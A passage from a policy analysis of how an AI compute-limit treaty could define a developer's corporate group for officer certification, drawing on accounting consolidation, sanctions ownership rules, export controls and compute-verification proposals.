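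Under FATCA, each bank in a group certifies for itself unless it joins a consolidated programme, in which one institution's officer certifies for all the banks that join. The parent's officer does not have to certify for the whole group. The group is still under pressure to comply because each member's status depends on the other members' compliance. An AI treaty could similarly allow sales of advanced chips to a developer only if every company in its group that trains models had filed a certificate.

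### Enron and the limits of counting shares

FATCA's majority test is simple to apply, but companies can easily plan around it. For example, if two companies each own exactly half of a joint venture, it belongs to neither group. American accountants had already seen that a rule based on ownership can fail badly.

Before 2003, a company could generally leave a special purpose entity out of its accounts if an independent investor controlled the entity and had put in equity worth at least 3% of its assets. Enron designed partnerships to meet this rule. In 1997 it wanted to buy out its partner in JEDI, an investment venture, without adding the venture's debt to its own books. A new partnership, Chewco, bought the partner's share with almost entirely borrowed money. Chewco's manager was Michael Kopper, an Enron employee who worked for Andrew Fastow, later Enron's finance chief. Barclays Bank provided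 most of the supposedly independent 3%, but JEDI put up $6.6 million in cash as security for the bank's money, so much of that stake was never at risk.

In November 2001, Enron admitted that Chewco had failed the test and that both entities belonged in its accounts. The correction added $711 million to its reported debt for 1997 alone. Enron filed for bankruptcy the following month. The 3% rule that Chewco broke was itself weak. A friendly outsider with a genuine 3% equity stake could have kept the same debts hidden, because a stake that small is little evidence of who runs an entity or who bears the losses if it fails.

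The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets American accounting rules, responded in 2003 with a test based on who would bear most of an entity's expected losses. In 2009 it adopted the present test, which combines power with economic exposure. An accountant first asks whether the entity is a variable interest entity. It usually is if it has too little equity to finance its activities without further support, or if its shareholders lack the usual power to direct it. Otherwise, whoever holds a majority of the votes normally consolidates it.

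Whether a company must consolidate a variable interest entity depends on judgement instead of votes. *Beyond the hype*, by the accounting newsletter Deep Quarry and the journalist Francine McKenna, quotes the guide that the audit firm EY uses. Under that guide, a company must consolidate the entity if it controls the decisions that matter most to the entity's performance and also stands to bear losses or receive benefits that could be significant. A company that meets both conditions is the "primary beneficiary". Deep Quarry and McKenna point out that no bright line separates the entities that pass from those that fail.

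### The international tests

Most countries outside the United States use International Financial Reporting Standards. One of these, IFRS 10, applies the same test of control to every kind of entity. An investor controls a company if it has power over the activities that significantly affect the company's returns, is exposed to returns that vary with the company's performance, and can use its power to affect those returns. The last condition separates owners from agents. For example, a manager who runs a fund for an ordinary fee has power over it but uses that power for the investors, so the manager does not consolidate the fund.

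Under IFRS 10, an investor can control a company with well under 50% of the votes. In one of the standard's examples, an investor with 48% has power because thousands of small shareholders hold the rest and none has more than 1%. An investor must also consider people who act on its behalf, such as someone who received their shares as a loan or contribution from the investor. Access to proprietary knowledge can count as a non-cash return, so a company that pays for a laboratory and receives only the finished model may still have the returns that the test requires.

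Consolidated accounts may still omit a subsidiary that is too small to matter to investors. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) closed this gap for tax reporting in 2015, when it designed country-by-country reporting for groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. The ultimate parent reports profits, taxes and staff for each country and lists every "constituent entity". The term covers entities in the consolidated accounts, entities left out solely because of size or materiality, and foreign branches that keep separate accounts. Private groups must also list the entities that would appear in consolidated accounts if their shares were publicly traded.

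A compute limit must cover small entities, because a subsidiary that rents its computers may own almost nothing and still train a very large model.

### Hyperion: a training site outside Meta's accounts

AI companies now finance data centres through the kind of entity that these accounting tests address. Hyperion, in Richland Parish, Louisiana, is Meta's largest AI training cluster, according to *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*, an announcement by the state's economic development agency, Opportunity Louisiana. In October 2025, Meta (2025) announced a joint venture to develop and own the campus. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital hold 80% and Meta holds 20%. The partners committed about $27 billion for buildings, power, cooling and network connections. Meta manages the construction and the property, and will rent the entire campus.

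The borrowing is on Blue Owl's side. Beignet Investor, the holding company that owns the 80% stake, sold $27.3 billion of bonds, according to Slashdot's *Meta Auditor EY Raised Red Flag on Data-Center Accounting*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The bonds run for about 24 years, according to The Straits Times' *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* (2026). Meta's leases begin in 2029 and last only four years, with options to renew for up to 20 years in total.

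Meta bridges the difference with a guarantee. If it leaves and the campus is then worth less than an agreed amount, Meta may have to pay the shortfall, up to a limit that starts at about $28 billion and falls over time. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025), this guarantee set off a bidding war among lenders.

Meta leaves the venture's assets and debts out of its accounts, although its exposure alone would suggest that it should consolidate them. In its quarterly report to 31 March 2026, Meta put its maximum possible loss at $45.99 billion, about 19 times the carrying value of its stake. But the American test for consolidation also requires power over the decisions that most affect the venture's economic performance. Meta concluded that these are the decisions about remarketing the campus, such as negotiating with future tenants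 and selling buildings, and it does not have the power to direct them.

EY accepted this conclusion but listed it as a critical audit matter, meaning an especially difficult judgement in the audit. *Hyperion irony designed for invisibility now on everyone's radar*, a column in IFR, argues that the treatment "sits uneasily" with the risk that the bond investors believed they were taking. Deep Quarry and McKenna caution that the label is not evidence of aggressive accounting. The treatment may well be correct, but it means a company can build a site, manage it, rent all of it and guarantee much of its value without controlling it for accounting purposes.

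The effect on a training certificate is smaller than these sums suggest, because the venture owns buildings and infrastructure and does not train models. If Meta trains a model at Hyperion, even a certificate that covers only Meta would include the run. The danger arises when the parent's accounts omit both such a venture and the tenant training models at its site. Neither would then be in the group, and the parent's controls would not have to collect records from either.

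Hyperion is not unusual. Meta has announced a similar venture in El Paso, and funds that BlackRock manages will own 80% of it. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports on the Federal Reserve's estimate of the AI commitments that large technology companies do not carry as debt on their balance sheets. Many of these are ordinary leases and supply contracts, but a treaty that adopted the accounting boundary would leave the other party to each contract outside the certificate.

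### The worked example under a group certificate

Suppose P's officer must now certify that P and the entities it controls did not together train any model with more than 10^26 operations without authorization. The table compares a share test like FATCA's with the accounting tests of control, assuming that votes and value match the ownership figures.

| Company | Majority share test | Accounting tests of control | Operations added to the group's count |
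|---|---|---|---|
| F | In: P owns 60% | In | 0.9 × 10^26 |
| J | In: P and F own 75% between them | In, unless the outsiders can block the main decisions | 0.9 × 10^26 on the same model |
| D | Out: P owns nothing | Depends on P's power over D's main activities | None, because D trains nothing |
| N | Out on paper | In, if P directs N and benefits from it | 2 × 10^26 on a second model |

With F and J both in the group, the model they trained one after the other has a total of 1.8 × 10^26 operations, so P's officer cannot truthfully sign. The words "together" and "any model" are both necessary, because a group certificate that described each run separately would list two runs below the limit and still be true.

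J shows why a treaty might want both kinds of test. If the outsiders, who own 25%, could veto J's budget and training plans, they and P would probably have joint control, and P's accounts would show J as a single investment. The share test would still cover J, since a veto does not reduce P's and F's 75%. But if P and F cut their combined stake to exactly 50% and kept the right to appoint J's managers, the share test would leave J out and IFRS 10 would probably include it.

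D raises the same question as Hyperion. P has the economic exposure because it rents all of D's capacity and guarantees D's debt. But if D's investors decide whom to rent to next and when to sell, P can argue that it lacks power over D. Including D in the group would add no operations, but it would require P to collect D's records of machine use, which could expose false logs from F or J.

N belongs in P's group if the former employee holds the shares for P. Under IFRS 10's example of a person who acts for an investor, P could not ignore shares it had paid for. But someone first has to establish that P paid for them and that P chooses what N trains. A duty to maintain controls would help a little, because the money leaves P's accounts and the officer must vouch for how P tracks large payments. It would help much less if the money passed through several lenders before reaching the former employee.

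### What a treaty clause would have to add

A treaty could start from the accounting definition of a group, but that definition serves investors, who want to know which assets and debts stand behind their shares, while inspectors want to know who can order a training run. The clause would therefore need to define power as the ability to decide what an entity trains, how many operations it uses or who receives the model. That power should be enough by itself to place the entity in the parent's group. If the clause also required economic exposure, a parent could fund a laboratory through a gift and argue about whether it received any returns.

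The clause should drop the materiality threshold, set any minimum in operations, and cover private groups and small entities, as country-by-country reporting does. It would also have to remove an exception in IFRS 10 that lets investment funds record most of the companies they control as investments without combining their accounts. Otherwise, a fund that controlled two laboratories could be the ultimate parent of both without having either in its consolidated group.

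Accounts describe a group on a particular date, but the certificate should cover every entity that P controlled at any time in the year, for the part of the year when P controlled it. FATCA suggests a workable rule for a company that P buys during the year. When a bank with its own existing duties joins a consolidated programme, the certifying institution may rely on a written certificate from the bank or its previous certifier for the earlier months, unless it knows that certificate to be unreliable. P could likewise obtain a signed count of earlier operations from the seller. P should also have to add the operations already used to train any model it acquires. Otherwise, the group could leave out those operations by buying a partly trained model.

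Joint ventures need a separate rule. If two developers each own half of a training company and have equal say over it, both may leave it out of their accounts. A treaty could require each of them to count all of the venture's operations. Counting a run twice would distort financial accounts, but it does no harm in a certificate that only has to show whether a model crossed a limit.

The clause must also say who signs if the ultimate parent is in a non-party state. Under the OECD's rules, if the parent's country does not collect the group's tax report, another country where the group operates can require a local member to file it. A treaty could similarly require an officer of the group's highest company in each member state to sign instead. That officer would have far less authority than the parent's, and might be unable to obtain records from a sister company that answers only to the foreign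 parent. In that case, the officer could honestly sign only a qualified certificate that lists the companies that refused. FATCA's experience suggests that such a certificate would have little effect unless it led to a consequence for the group, such as the loss of chip supplies.

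## View three: count ownership shares and name the beneficial owners

Under this view, the certificate would cover every company in which the parent holds at least a fixed percentage of the shares, usually 50%, and the group's owners would also have to be named. A group certificate based on control requires the signer to use judgement. P's officer may have to decide whether a veto in a shareholders' agreement stops P from controlling J, and Meta's treatment of Hyperion depended on who could find new tenants for the campus. An officer who could go to prison for a wrong answer has good reason to prefer a rule that can be applied with only a share register and some arithmetic.

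A fixed percentage lets an inspector reproduce the signer's calculation. It also makes a false certificate easier to prosecute, because an officer who left out a 60%-owned subsidiary can't claim an honest disagreement about whether the company controlled it. And it is roughly fair to the signer, since a majority of the votes normally elects the board, which can order engineers to hand over their logs.

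British sanctions law gives some idea of how burdensome a control test can be. Firms must judge whether a sanctioned person could control a company, and the authorities can penalize them for a wrong answer even if they had no reason to suspect a breach. The Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI) received 42 responses when the government asked about this test in 2026. According to OFSI's *Ownership and control*, firms reported higher costs when they had to assess control on limited information, because they hired outside lawyers and delayed decisions or passed them to senior staff. These firms are not neutral, since they would benefit from a narrower test. But the government also suspects that strict liability has led some firms to turn away lawful business.

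### The 50 Percent Rule

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury office that administers sanctions, keeps a list of people and companies whose property it has blocked. Americans generally may not deal with them. Under OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014), any entity in which blocked persons own 50% or more is also blocked, even if it is not on the list.

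The 2014 guidance adds together the stakes of different blocked owners, so two owners with 25% each are enough to block a company. It also counts indirect holdings. Kharon, a sanctions-risk research company, explains that the calculation restarts at each level of a chain. Suppose two blocked companies own 35% and 15% of a third company, which owns 50% of a fourth. The third company is blocked because its blocked owners hold 50% in total. Its whole stake in the fourth then counts, so the fourth is blocked too, even though the original two owners have an economic interest of only 25% in it. The rule ignores this dilution because whoever runs the third company decides how it votes in the fourth.

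Control alone does not trigger the rule. If a blocked person held 49% of a company's shares and a contractual right to appoint every director, the company would still fall outside the rule. OFAC advises caution with such companies and warns that it may list them later.

A treaty would have to adapt the method of adding stakes together, because sanctions law adds up the holdings of people already on a list, and a compute limit has no such list. The nearest equivalent would be all the developers bound by the limit. If four of them each held 25% of a training company, none would have a majority, but together they would own all of it. The treaty could require each of the four to count all of the company's operations. Stakes held by passive investors such as pension funds would not be included in the total.

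### Adding control to the share count

The European Union also treats a company as belonging to sanctioned persons if together they hold 50% or more of it, according to guidance from the Council of the EU (2024), which represents the member governments. The guidance adds eight signs of control, any one of which is enough to establish it unless the facts of the case show otherwise. They include the power to appoint most of the board, a right to use the company's assets, and a guarantee of its debts.

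In 2026 the EU's Court of Justice both strengthened and limited the presumptions. It ruled in March that a sanctioned person's 50% shareholding creates a presumption that they control the company and its funds, but that both the person and the company must be able to rebut it (Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-84/24* (2026)). In May it held that governments can freeze assets in a trust even if the sanctioned person has no direct legal link to them. Reuters' *EU can freeze Russian assets held by trusts, court rules* (2026) quotes the court's view that ownership and control should cover "all forms of power or influence exercised over assets".

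The European Court of Justice set a limit in September, in a case about Inter Rao Lietuva, a Lithuanian electricity importer. The Russian energy company Inter Rao indirectly owned 51% of it, and Lithuania had listed the importer on the ground that state shareholdings put it under President Putin's control. According to Global Sanctions' *European Court of Justice judgment on national lists of entities* (2026), the court held that a link to a sanctioned person is not enough. Authorities need "objective and sufficiently solid" evidence of ownership or control, and the autocratic character of the Russian state is not sufficient by itself. An AI inspector would face the same difficulty if the only evidence that P runs N were that the two companies' staff know each other.

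British law sets the share test slightly higher, at more than 50%, and generally does not add together the stakes of different sanctioned owners, according to Steptoe's *OFAC and OFSI publish first joint sanctions compliance guide*. The law also covers a company if a sanctioned person can appoint most of its board, or if it is reasonable to expect that they could have it run as they wish. The UK government's *Ownership and Control Test in UK Financial Sanctions Regulations* (2026) gives the example of a founder who transfers all his shares to three associates and resigns as a director. He never interferes again, but an old deed still lets him replace most of the board by written notice. The company remains under his control even if he never uses the deed.

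This test is hard for a bank to apply, because the bank may never see the deed. P's officer can apply it more easily, because P is a party to its own contracts. The uncertainty that British firms complain about would therefore be less of a problem for an honest signer than for the inspector who has to check the certificate from outside.

### The Affiliates Rule

American export controls had no ownership test of this kind until September 2025. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations that need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology. Under the "legally distinct" standard, the restrictions applied to a listed company's branches in the same country, which were legally part of the company, but a separately incorporated subsidiary could keep buying unless BIS listed it too.

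BIS objected in the Federal Register (2025) that, under that standard, listed companies could get around the restrictions by creating new foreign companies, and BIS had to write a new rule to add each one. It called the gap a "significant loophole" in its press release, *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025). The Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, extended the restrictions to any foreign entity in which listed entities own 50% or more. BIS borrowed OFAC's method, including its treatment of ownership chains and combined stakes, partly because exporters already used it.

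BIS made the consequences stricter in one respect. If a company's owners are subject to different restrictions, the harshest apply to the whole company. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb gives the example of a company owned 45% by an entity on a separate military list and 10% by one on the Entity List. The broader Entity List restrictions apply to that company. Treaty drafters could use the same principle to decide which limit applies to a joint venture whose owners come from states with different limits.

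If an exporter knows that a listed entity owns part of a customer but cannot find out how much, the rule also requires it to resolve the question, get a licence or find an exception before shipping. An AI certificate could similarly require the signer to count a company in full whenever the size of the parent's stake is unclear. An officer certifying "to my knowledge" would then no longer benefit from not asking.

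Exporters objected mainly to the work of tracing ownership. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adopts 50% ‘Affiliates’ Rule Across Entity List* describes "eye-popping obligations" to investigate the ownership of business partners, and exporters are liable for mistakes even when they are not at fault. BIS conceded that reliable ownership data can be hard to get, especially for private companies, and that the government's screening list would no longer name everyone the restrictions covered. It expected the main change to bring only 170 more licence applications a year, but that figure leaves out the work of checking customers who turn out not to need a licence. The objection is weaker against a parent's certificate, since P knows which shares it holds, but it would apply fully to a chip supplier that had to find out who owns F.

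The Affiliates Rule also extends restrictions only downwards, from a listed company to the companies it owns. Kharon points out that the restrictions do not reach a listed company's unlisted parent. It follows that they do not reach a sister company that the parent owns separately. A treaty would avoid this gap if an officer of the ultimate parent signed the certification, because every subsidiary would be below that parent. The gap would reappear if the parent were in a non-party state and an officer of a lower company had to sign instead.

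The rule was in force for six weeks. On 30 October 2025, after trade talks with China, the United States announced a one-year suspension, and China agreed to suspend its new controls on rare earths for the same period. The US suspension took effect on 10 November and covered affiliates of every listed entity, including those with no connection to China (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*). BIS later extended it from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027 and left the public comments on the rule for later rulemaking (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). China also extended the suspension of its export controls on 16 American entities by two months (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities*, 2026).

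The episode provides little evidence about whether counting ownership shares works, because the two governments traded the rule away before anyone could measure its effect. It does show that an ownership test is vulnerable when one government can suspend it. If a treaty's text set the percentage, a member could not lawfully suspend it in a bilateral deal.

BIS does not always count ownership shares. Its November 2026 rule on remote access to advanced chips instead depends on where a customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

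### What happens when P sells 11% of F

In the worked example, the 50 Percent Rule puts both F and J in P's group, because P owns 60% of F, and P and F together own 75% of J. P's economic share of J is lower, at 61% (its own 40% plus 60% of F's 35%). As before, P's officer cannot truthfully sign the certification.

Now suppose P sells 11% of F, so that its stake falls to 49%. F drops out along with its 35% stake in J, which leaves P's group with only 40% of J, so J drops out too. P's economic share of J has barely changed, at about 57% (40% plus 49% of 35%). If thousands of small investors hold the other 51% of F, P can probably still decide how F votes, as in IFRS 10's example of the 48% shareholder. The small share sale lets P's officer leave 1.8 × 10^26 operations out of the certificate.

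Drafters could change the calculation in several ways. The table shows the effect of each on F and J.

| Test | F before the sale | J before the sale | F after the sale | J after the sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more, counting all of a covered company's stake | In (60%) | In (75%) | Out (49%) | Out (40%) |
| 50% or more, multiplying stakes along the chain | In (60%) | In (61%) | Out (49%) | In (57%) |
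| 25% or more, counting all of a covered company's stake | In (60%) | In (75%) | In (49%) | In (75%) |
| EU tests of ownership and control | In | In | In, if P still directs F | In, if P still directs F's votes |

Multiplying the stakes would keep J in the group until P's holding in F fell below about 29%. But that method fails in longer chains. If P owned 60% of a company that owned 60% of another, the product would be 36%. The second company would fall outside the group even though P could outvote everyone else at both levels. A certificate could avoid both problems by covering any company that passes either calculation.

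BIS invited comments on whether its own threshold should be below 50%. A lower threshold would make evasion harder. At 25%, P would have to sell more than half of its stake in F and more than a third of its direct stake in J. But a 25% shareholder may have no power to obtain training logs, so its officer would have to certify for a company that could refuse to cooperate. Up to four shareholders might also have to certify for the same company.

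No ownership threshold covers D or N, because P holds no shares in either on paper. The EU's signs of control work better for D, since P leases all of D's capacity and guarantees its debt, and either fact would create a presumption against P. They also give an inspector a starting point for N, whose owner used to work for P, because the Council's examples of possible front persons include a new owner who is a former employee of the sanctioned person. But the inspector would still have to find out who paid for the training.

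### Stakes just under half

Sanctioned owners have made sales like P's. In April 2022, Britain froze the assets of Vladimir Yevtushenkov, the founder of the Russian conglomerate Sistema. He promptly transferred 10% of the company to his son Felix, cutting his own stake to 49.2% and raising Felix's to 15.2%, according to Reuters' *Russian billionaire Yevtushenkov cedes control of Sistema after UK sanctions* (2022). Sistema said the sanctions were personal and did not target his companies.

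The fertilizer magnate Dmitry Mazepin had done something similar a month earlier, after the EU sanctioned him. Interfax's *Mazepin reduces stake in UralChem to below 50%, steps down as CEO* reported that he sold 52% of the company that owns Uralchem to an unnamed buyer and kept 48%. At Alfa-Bank, two shareholders divested, and the bank stressed that none of the remaining stakes was large enough for control (Fojcik (2022)).

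Financial Advisor's *Russian billionaires reshape their fortunes while they can* calls such divestment a "popular maneuver". These individual cases don't show how common the practice is. They also don't prove that the sellers kept control, though there is reason to ask when the buyer is the seller's son or hasn't been publicly named.

In an earlier case, the United States sanctioned the aluminium magnate Oleg Deripaska in 2018, and he cut his stake in En+ Group from 70% to 45% through share transfers and donations to get the company off OFAC's list. OFAC agreed to remove it, but also cited the independent directors who now made up most of the board. Although OFAC has an ownership rule, it considered control before removing a company it had listed by name.

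Defenders of a share count reply that other tests can deal with the remaining cases. The EU guidance treats a transfer of shares shortly before or after a person comes under sanctions as a possible sign of retained control, and it expressly includes small transfers that take the seller below the threshold. Under the Affiliates Rule, a large minority stake or overlapping boards would be a red flag requiring the exporter to investigate further. The British government responded to the Sistema transfer a year later, in April 2023, by sanctioning Felix Yevtushenkov and his sister Tatiana. It accused Tatiana of acting on her father's behalf or at his direction, according to the official reasons reproduced by the Government of Jersey (2024). Interfax's *Tatiana Yevtushenkova removed from UK sanctions list* (2025) reports that the government removed her from the list in September 2025 without giving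 a reason.

OFAC has moved in the same direction with its March 2026 guidance on sham transactions, in which a blocked person transfers property on paper but keeps an interest in it. OFAC says it looks beyond legal formalities to "practical and economic realities", so a sham transfer leaves the property blocked. The law firm Davis Polk argues that the guidance erodes the bright line between ownership and control. Paul, Weiss' *OFAC issues guidance on sham transactions and sanctions evasion* adds that recent enforcement actions against two investment firms, GVA Capital and IPI Partners, had already made practitioners unsure how OFAC applies its own rule.

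Their complaint identifies the main weakness of the reply, which is that the signer can no longer rely on arithmetic alone once a red flag can override the percentage. A treaty could separate the two tests by having the officer certify on the share count alone, while the national agency could add a company by written notice if it found evidence of control. The officer would have to include that company from the date of the notice. This would protect an honest signer from prosecution over a doubtful judgement, but P could use F freely until the agency acted, which might be after the training run had finished.

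### Naming the people behind the shares

Counting ownership shares requires knowing who holds them. Beneficial-ownership laws make companies name their beneficial owners, and the usual threshold is 25%. Britain's register covers people who hold more than 25% of a company's shares or votes, and people who have significant influence or control by other means. The US Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in January 2021, covered anyone who owned 25% or more of a company or had "substantial control" of it.

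The American law now covers very few companies. In March 2025 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network exempted every company formed in the United States and presented the change as relief for small businesses. If N were a Delaware company, it would have had nothing to file. Only foreign companies registered to do business in a US state still had to report, and they did not have to name owners who were US persons.

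The 25% threshold is also easy to avoid on paper, since five friendly shareholders with 20% each would all fall below it. The control part of the test is meant to cover that case, but it depends on the company reporting truthfully. More basically, these laws require companies to name human beings, so if P secretly owned N and P's shares were widely held, N might have nobody to name. A treaty inspector would care much more about P, the company that paid for the training.

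New York's disclosure law for AI developers avoids that difficulty by requiring the names of "persons or entities". The law, section 1428 of the General Business Law, takes effect on 1 January 2027 as part of the amended RAISE Act. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The developer must renew the statement every two years, and sooner if the model changes owners or the information changes materially.

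Under subdivision 3, if the developer or its ultimate parent is privately or closely held, the developer's statement must name everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it or did so in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the statement must name only owners of 50% or more. The wording is unclear for a private laboratory with a publicly traded parent, which fits both descriptions. This would matter if F had to file and P were publicly traded, because P's 49% stake after the sale would appear on a 5% list but not on a 50% list.

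The penalty for failing to file, or for not correcting false information, is $1,000 a day. That is $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the $500 million in revenue that qualifies a developer as large. A company with a serious reason to hide an owner could treat the penalty as a running cost.

Section 1428 also covers a company's owners, while an officer's certificate has to cover the entities below the company in the chain of ownership. P would name its own shareholders but not F, J or N.

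A treaty could reverse the duty and require P to attach a list of every company in which it holds, or held in the previous five years, a stake of 5% or more. The officer would still certify operations only for companies above the 50% threshold, but the list would show P's 49% stake in F, its 40% stake in J, and when its stake in F fell. An inspector could then ask who bought the 11% that P sold and whether P still appoints F's board. N would be missing from the list, and if P had hidden its interest in N through a nominee, the omission would itself be a false statement.

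## View four: follow the computing power and its real user

P took F out of its group by selling 11% of F's shares, but the training did not change. The fourth view attaches the duty to the chips that run the training and to whoever they run it for, whichever company's name is on the contract.

The argument for this view is that computing power is much harder to obtain than a new company. P could set up a subsidiary with a form and a small fee, but that would not give it any more chips. Training a model with 10^26 operations takes about 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 100 days, if each averages 40% of its rated speed. Those chips cost several hundred million dollars and draw roughly 40 megawatts with their cooling, and only a handful of firms can design or manufacture them.

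The advantage shrinks as the limit falls. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets the limit at 10^24 operations. At that level, a forbidden run needs only about 290 H100s for the same 100 days, and these would fit in an ordinary server room.

### What verification researchers propose

Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart wrote *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* while both were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that campaigns against building superintelligence. They concede that many of the ideal technical tools do not exist yet, but argue that access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often substitute for them. The draft treaty that Scher later wrote with other colleagues would require any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need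 about five years to perform 10^24 operations.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check a large developer. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. A developer that defeated one would still face the others, although much of the technology has yet to be built or tested against a determined cheat. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Ben Harack and colleagues, examines tactics a cheating state might try and is more optimistic, concluding that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology.

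In all these proposals, officials track chips from the factory to a declared site, work out how many operations the site could have performed, and compare that with what its users declared. For example, 30,000 H100s running all year at 40% of rated speed perform about 3.7 × 10^26 operations. If the site's users declare 2.5 × 10^26, the missing 1.2 × 10^26 would be enough for a secret run over the limit.

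But the result depends heavily on the assumed speed. The gap is only 0.3 × 10^26 at 30% and 2.2 × 10^26 at 50%. An inspector can use bookkeeping to choose which sites to visit, but can establish what happened there only with machine logs or monitoring devices.

### A certificate that lists computing power

A treaty could require the signer to make the declaration that officials compare with the chips. P's certificate might read: "The attached schedule lists all AI computing that any person provided to, or used for, Company P or any company it controls in 2027. No model that this computing helped to train has received more than 10^26 operations in total without authorization."

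The schedule would list each site, the chips' owner, the company on the contract, the number of chips, the dates and the operations used on each model. The words "used for" extend the schedule to an outside contractor who trains a model to order. The second sentence covers the model's whole training history.

American export rules already use a list of this kind. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register) requires companies that apply to ship certain advanced chips to China to list remote users whose ultimate parents are headquartered in named countries. The buyer must also screen its own customers to keep unauthorized ones from using the chips remotely.

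Such a list is fairer to the signer than a duty to vouch for distant affiliates, because P's own contracts and invoices show most of the computing that P pays for. The agency can also check the list against reports from the data centre on its large customers and from the chipmaker on where it shipped the chips. To hide a run, P would then need false records from companies that have little reason to risk prison for it. That protection is weaker at a site like D, whose only customer is P.

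### The American rule on remote access

The United States has applied part of this approach since 19 November 2026, in section 744.24 of its export regulations. Until then, its export controls covered chips but mostly not the rental of chips. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS decided in 2009 that the regulations did not cover providing cloud computing capacity, and reaffirmed this in 2014. A company that could not lawfully buy a chip could therefore rent one abroad, as Chinese developers did.

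The new rule keeps much of that old position and applies the duty to the hardware. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre that will give "direct or indirect access" to significant computing power "to or for" certain companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered in Macau or in a group of countries under US arms embargoes, which includes China. BIS reviews applications case by case.

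The word "for" matters most to a treaty. Suppose a Malaysian contractor rents 2,000 H100s and uses them to train a model that a Chinese developer ordered. The developer never logs in to the machines, but in the ordinary sense of the word, the contractor is using them for the developer.

Computing power is "significant" above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its rated speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 15,832. A data centre could therefore serve these customers with up to 757 H100s without exceeding the threshold. With Nvidia's later B200, the limit would be about 330 chips.

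Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold applies to a single data centre or to several networked to share resources and balance work as a unified whole. The rule also removes the usual exemption for foreign-made products that contain only a small share of American parts, so the chips are still covered when installed in a foreign-made server.

A data centre can also come under the rule after it has bought its chips. American regulations treat a change in an item's use within a foreign country as a "transfer", even if the item never moves. If a data centre in Thailand serves only Thai customers for a year and then rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, it needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. The equivalent for a certificate would be a duty to report during the year whenever the user of a large cluster changes.

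Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The threat applies to future chip orders because the United States cannot easily take back chips already installed. A treaty body would have the same difficulty recovering chips from a non-party state.

The supplier's state of mind matters here, as it does for the signer of a certificate. Under American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is very likely true, and is inferred when someone deliberately avoids the facts. Data centres must also investigate whether anyone in the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. A certificate could use export law's definition of knowledge.

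### Capacity is not the same as operations

The American threshold measures how fast a customer can compute, while a treaty limit would count how much it has computed. Under the American rule, a supplier would need a licence to rent 10,000 H100s abroad to a Chinese company for one day, but not to rent 757 to another for a year, even though the second company could perform about 28 times as many operations.

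This gap hardly matters for a treaty limit of 10^26, because 757 H100s would need more than ten years to reach it. But they would pass the 10^24 ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues in about 39 days. A treaty with a low ceiling would need a much lower reporting threshold, or a requirement to add up each customer's use over time.

Splitting the work between data centres helps a developer less than splitting it between companies. If P rented 757 chips at each of eleven unconnected sites, it would have enough capacity to perform 10^26 operations in a year. But it could not train one model at all eleven sites at once without connecting them, which might make them linked data centres. P could instead pass the model from one site to the next, but the run would then take as long as it would at a single site.

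Newer training methods weaken this protection. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method that lets groups of chips work mostly on their own and exchange results only occasionally over slower connections. P could rent from eleven unrelated operators and connect the sites with its own software. Each operator would see a customer below the threshold and wouldn't know about the others, so whether the sites were "linked" might depend on a fact known only to P. This is a good reason to combine reports from data centres with a signed list from the customer, since P's officer can see all eleven contracts.

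The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see. The same chips can train a general-purpose model the next day, so the exemption works only if someone knows what the chips are doing. A certificate should therefore list computing by chips and dates, and give the stated purpose in a separate column, where an inspector can challenge it.

### The headquarters of the ultimate parent

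Since November 2023, American export controls on chips have depended partly on where the buyer's ultimate parent is located. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* explains that selling to a company whose parent is headquartered in China requires a licence, even if the company is located elsewhere. Regulators therefore treat a Chinese developer's subsidiary in Singapore like the developer, without calculating ownership percentages.

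The change of administration left it unclear whether the headquarters test still applied. The Biden administration had moved the test into a provision that its AI Diffusion Rule rewrote in January 2025, and four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. BIS did not publish guidance that the headquarters requirement had applied all along until 31 May 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*. Data centres that had received chips without the right licence could keep using them until further notice.

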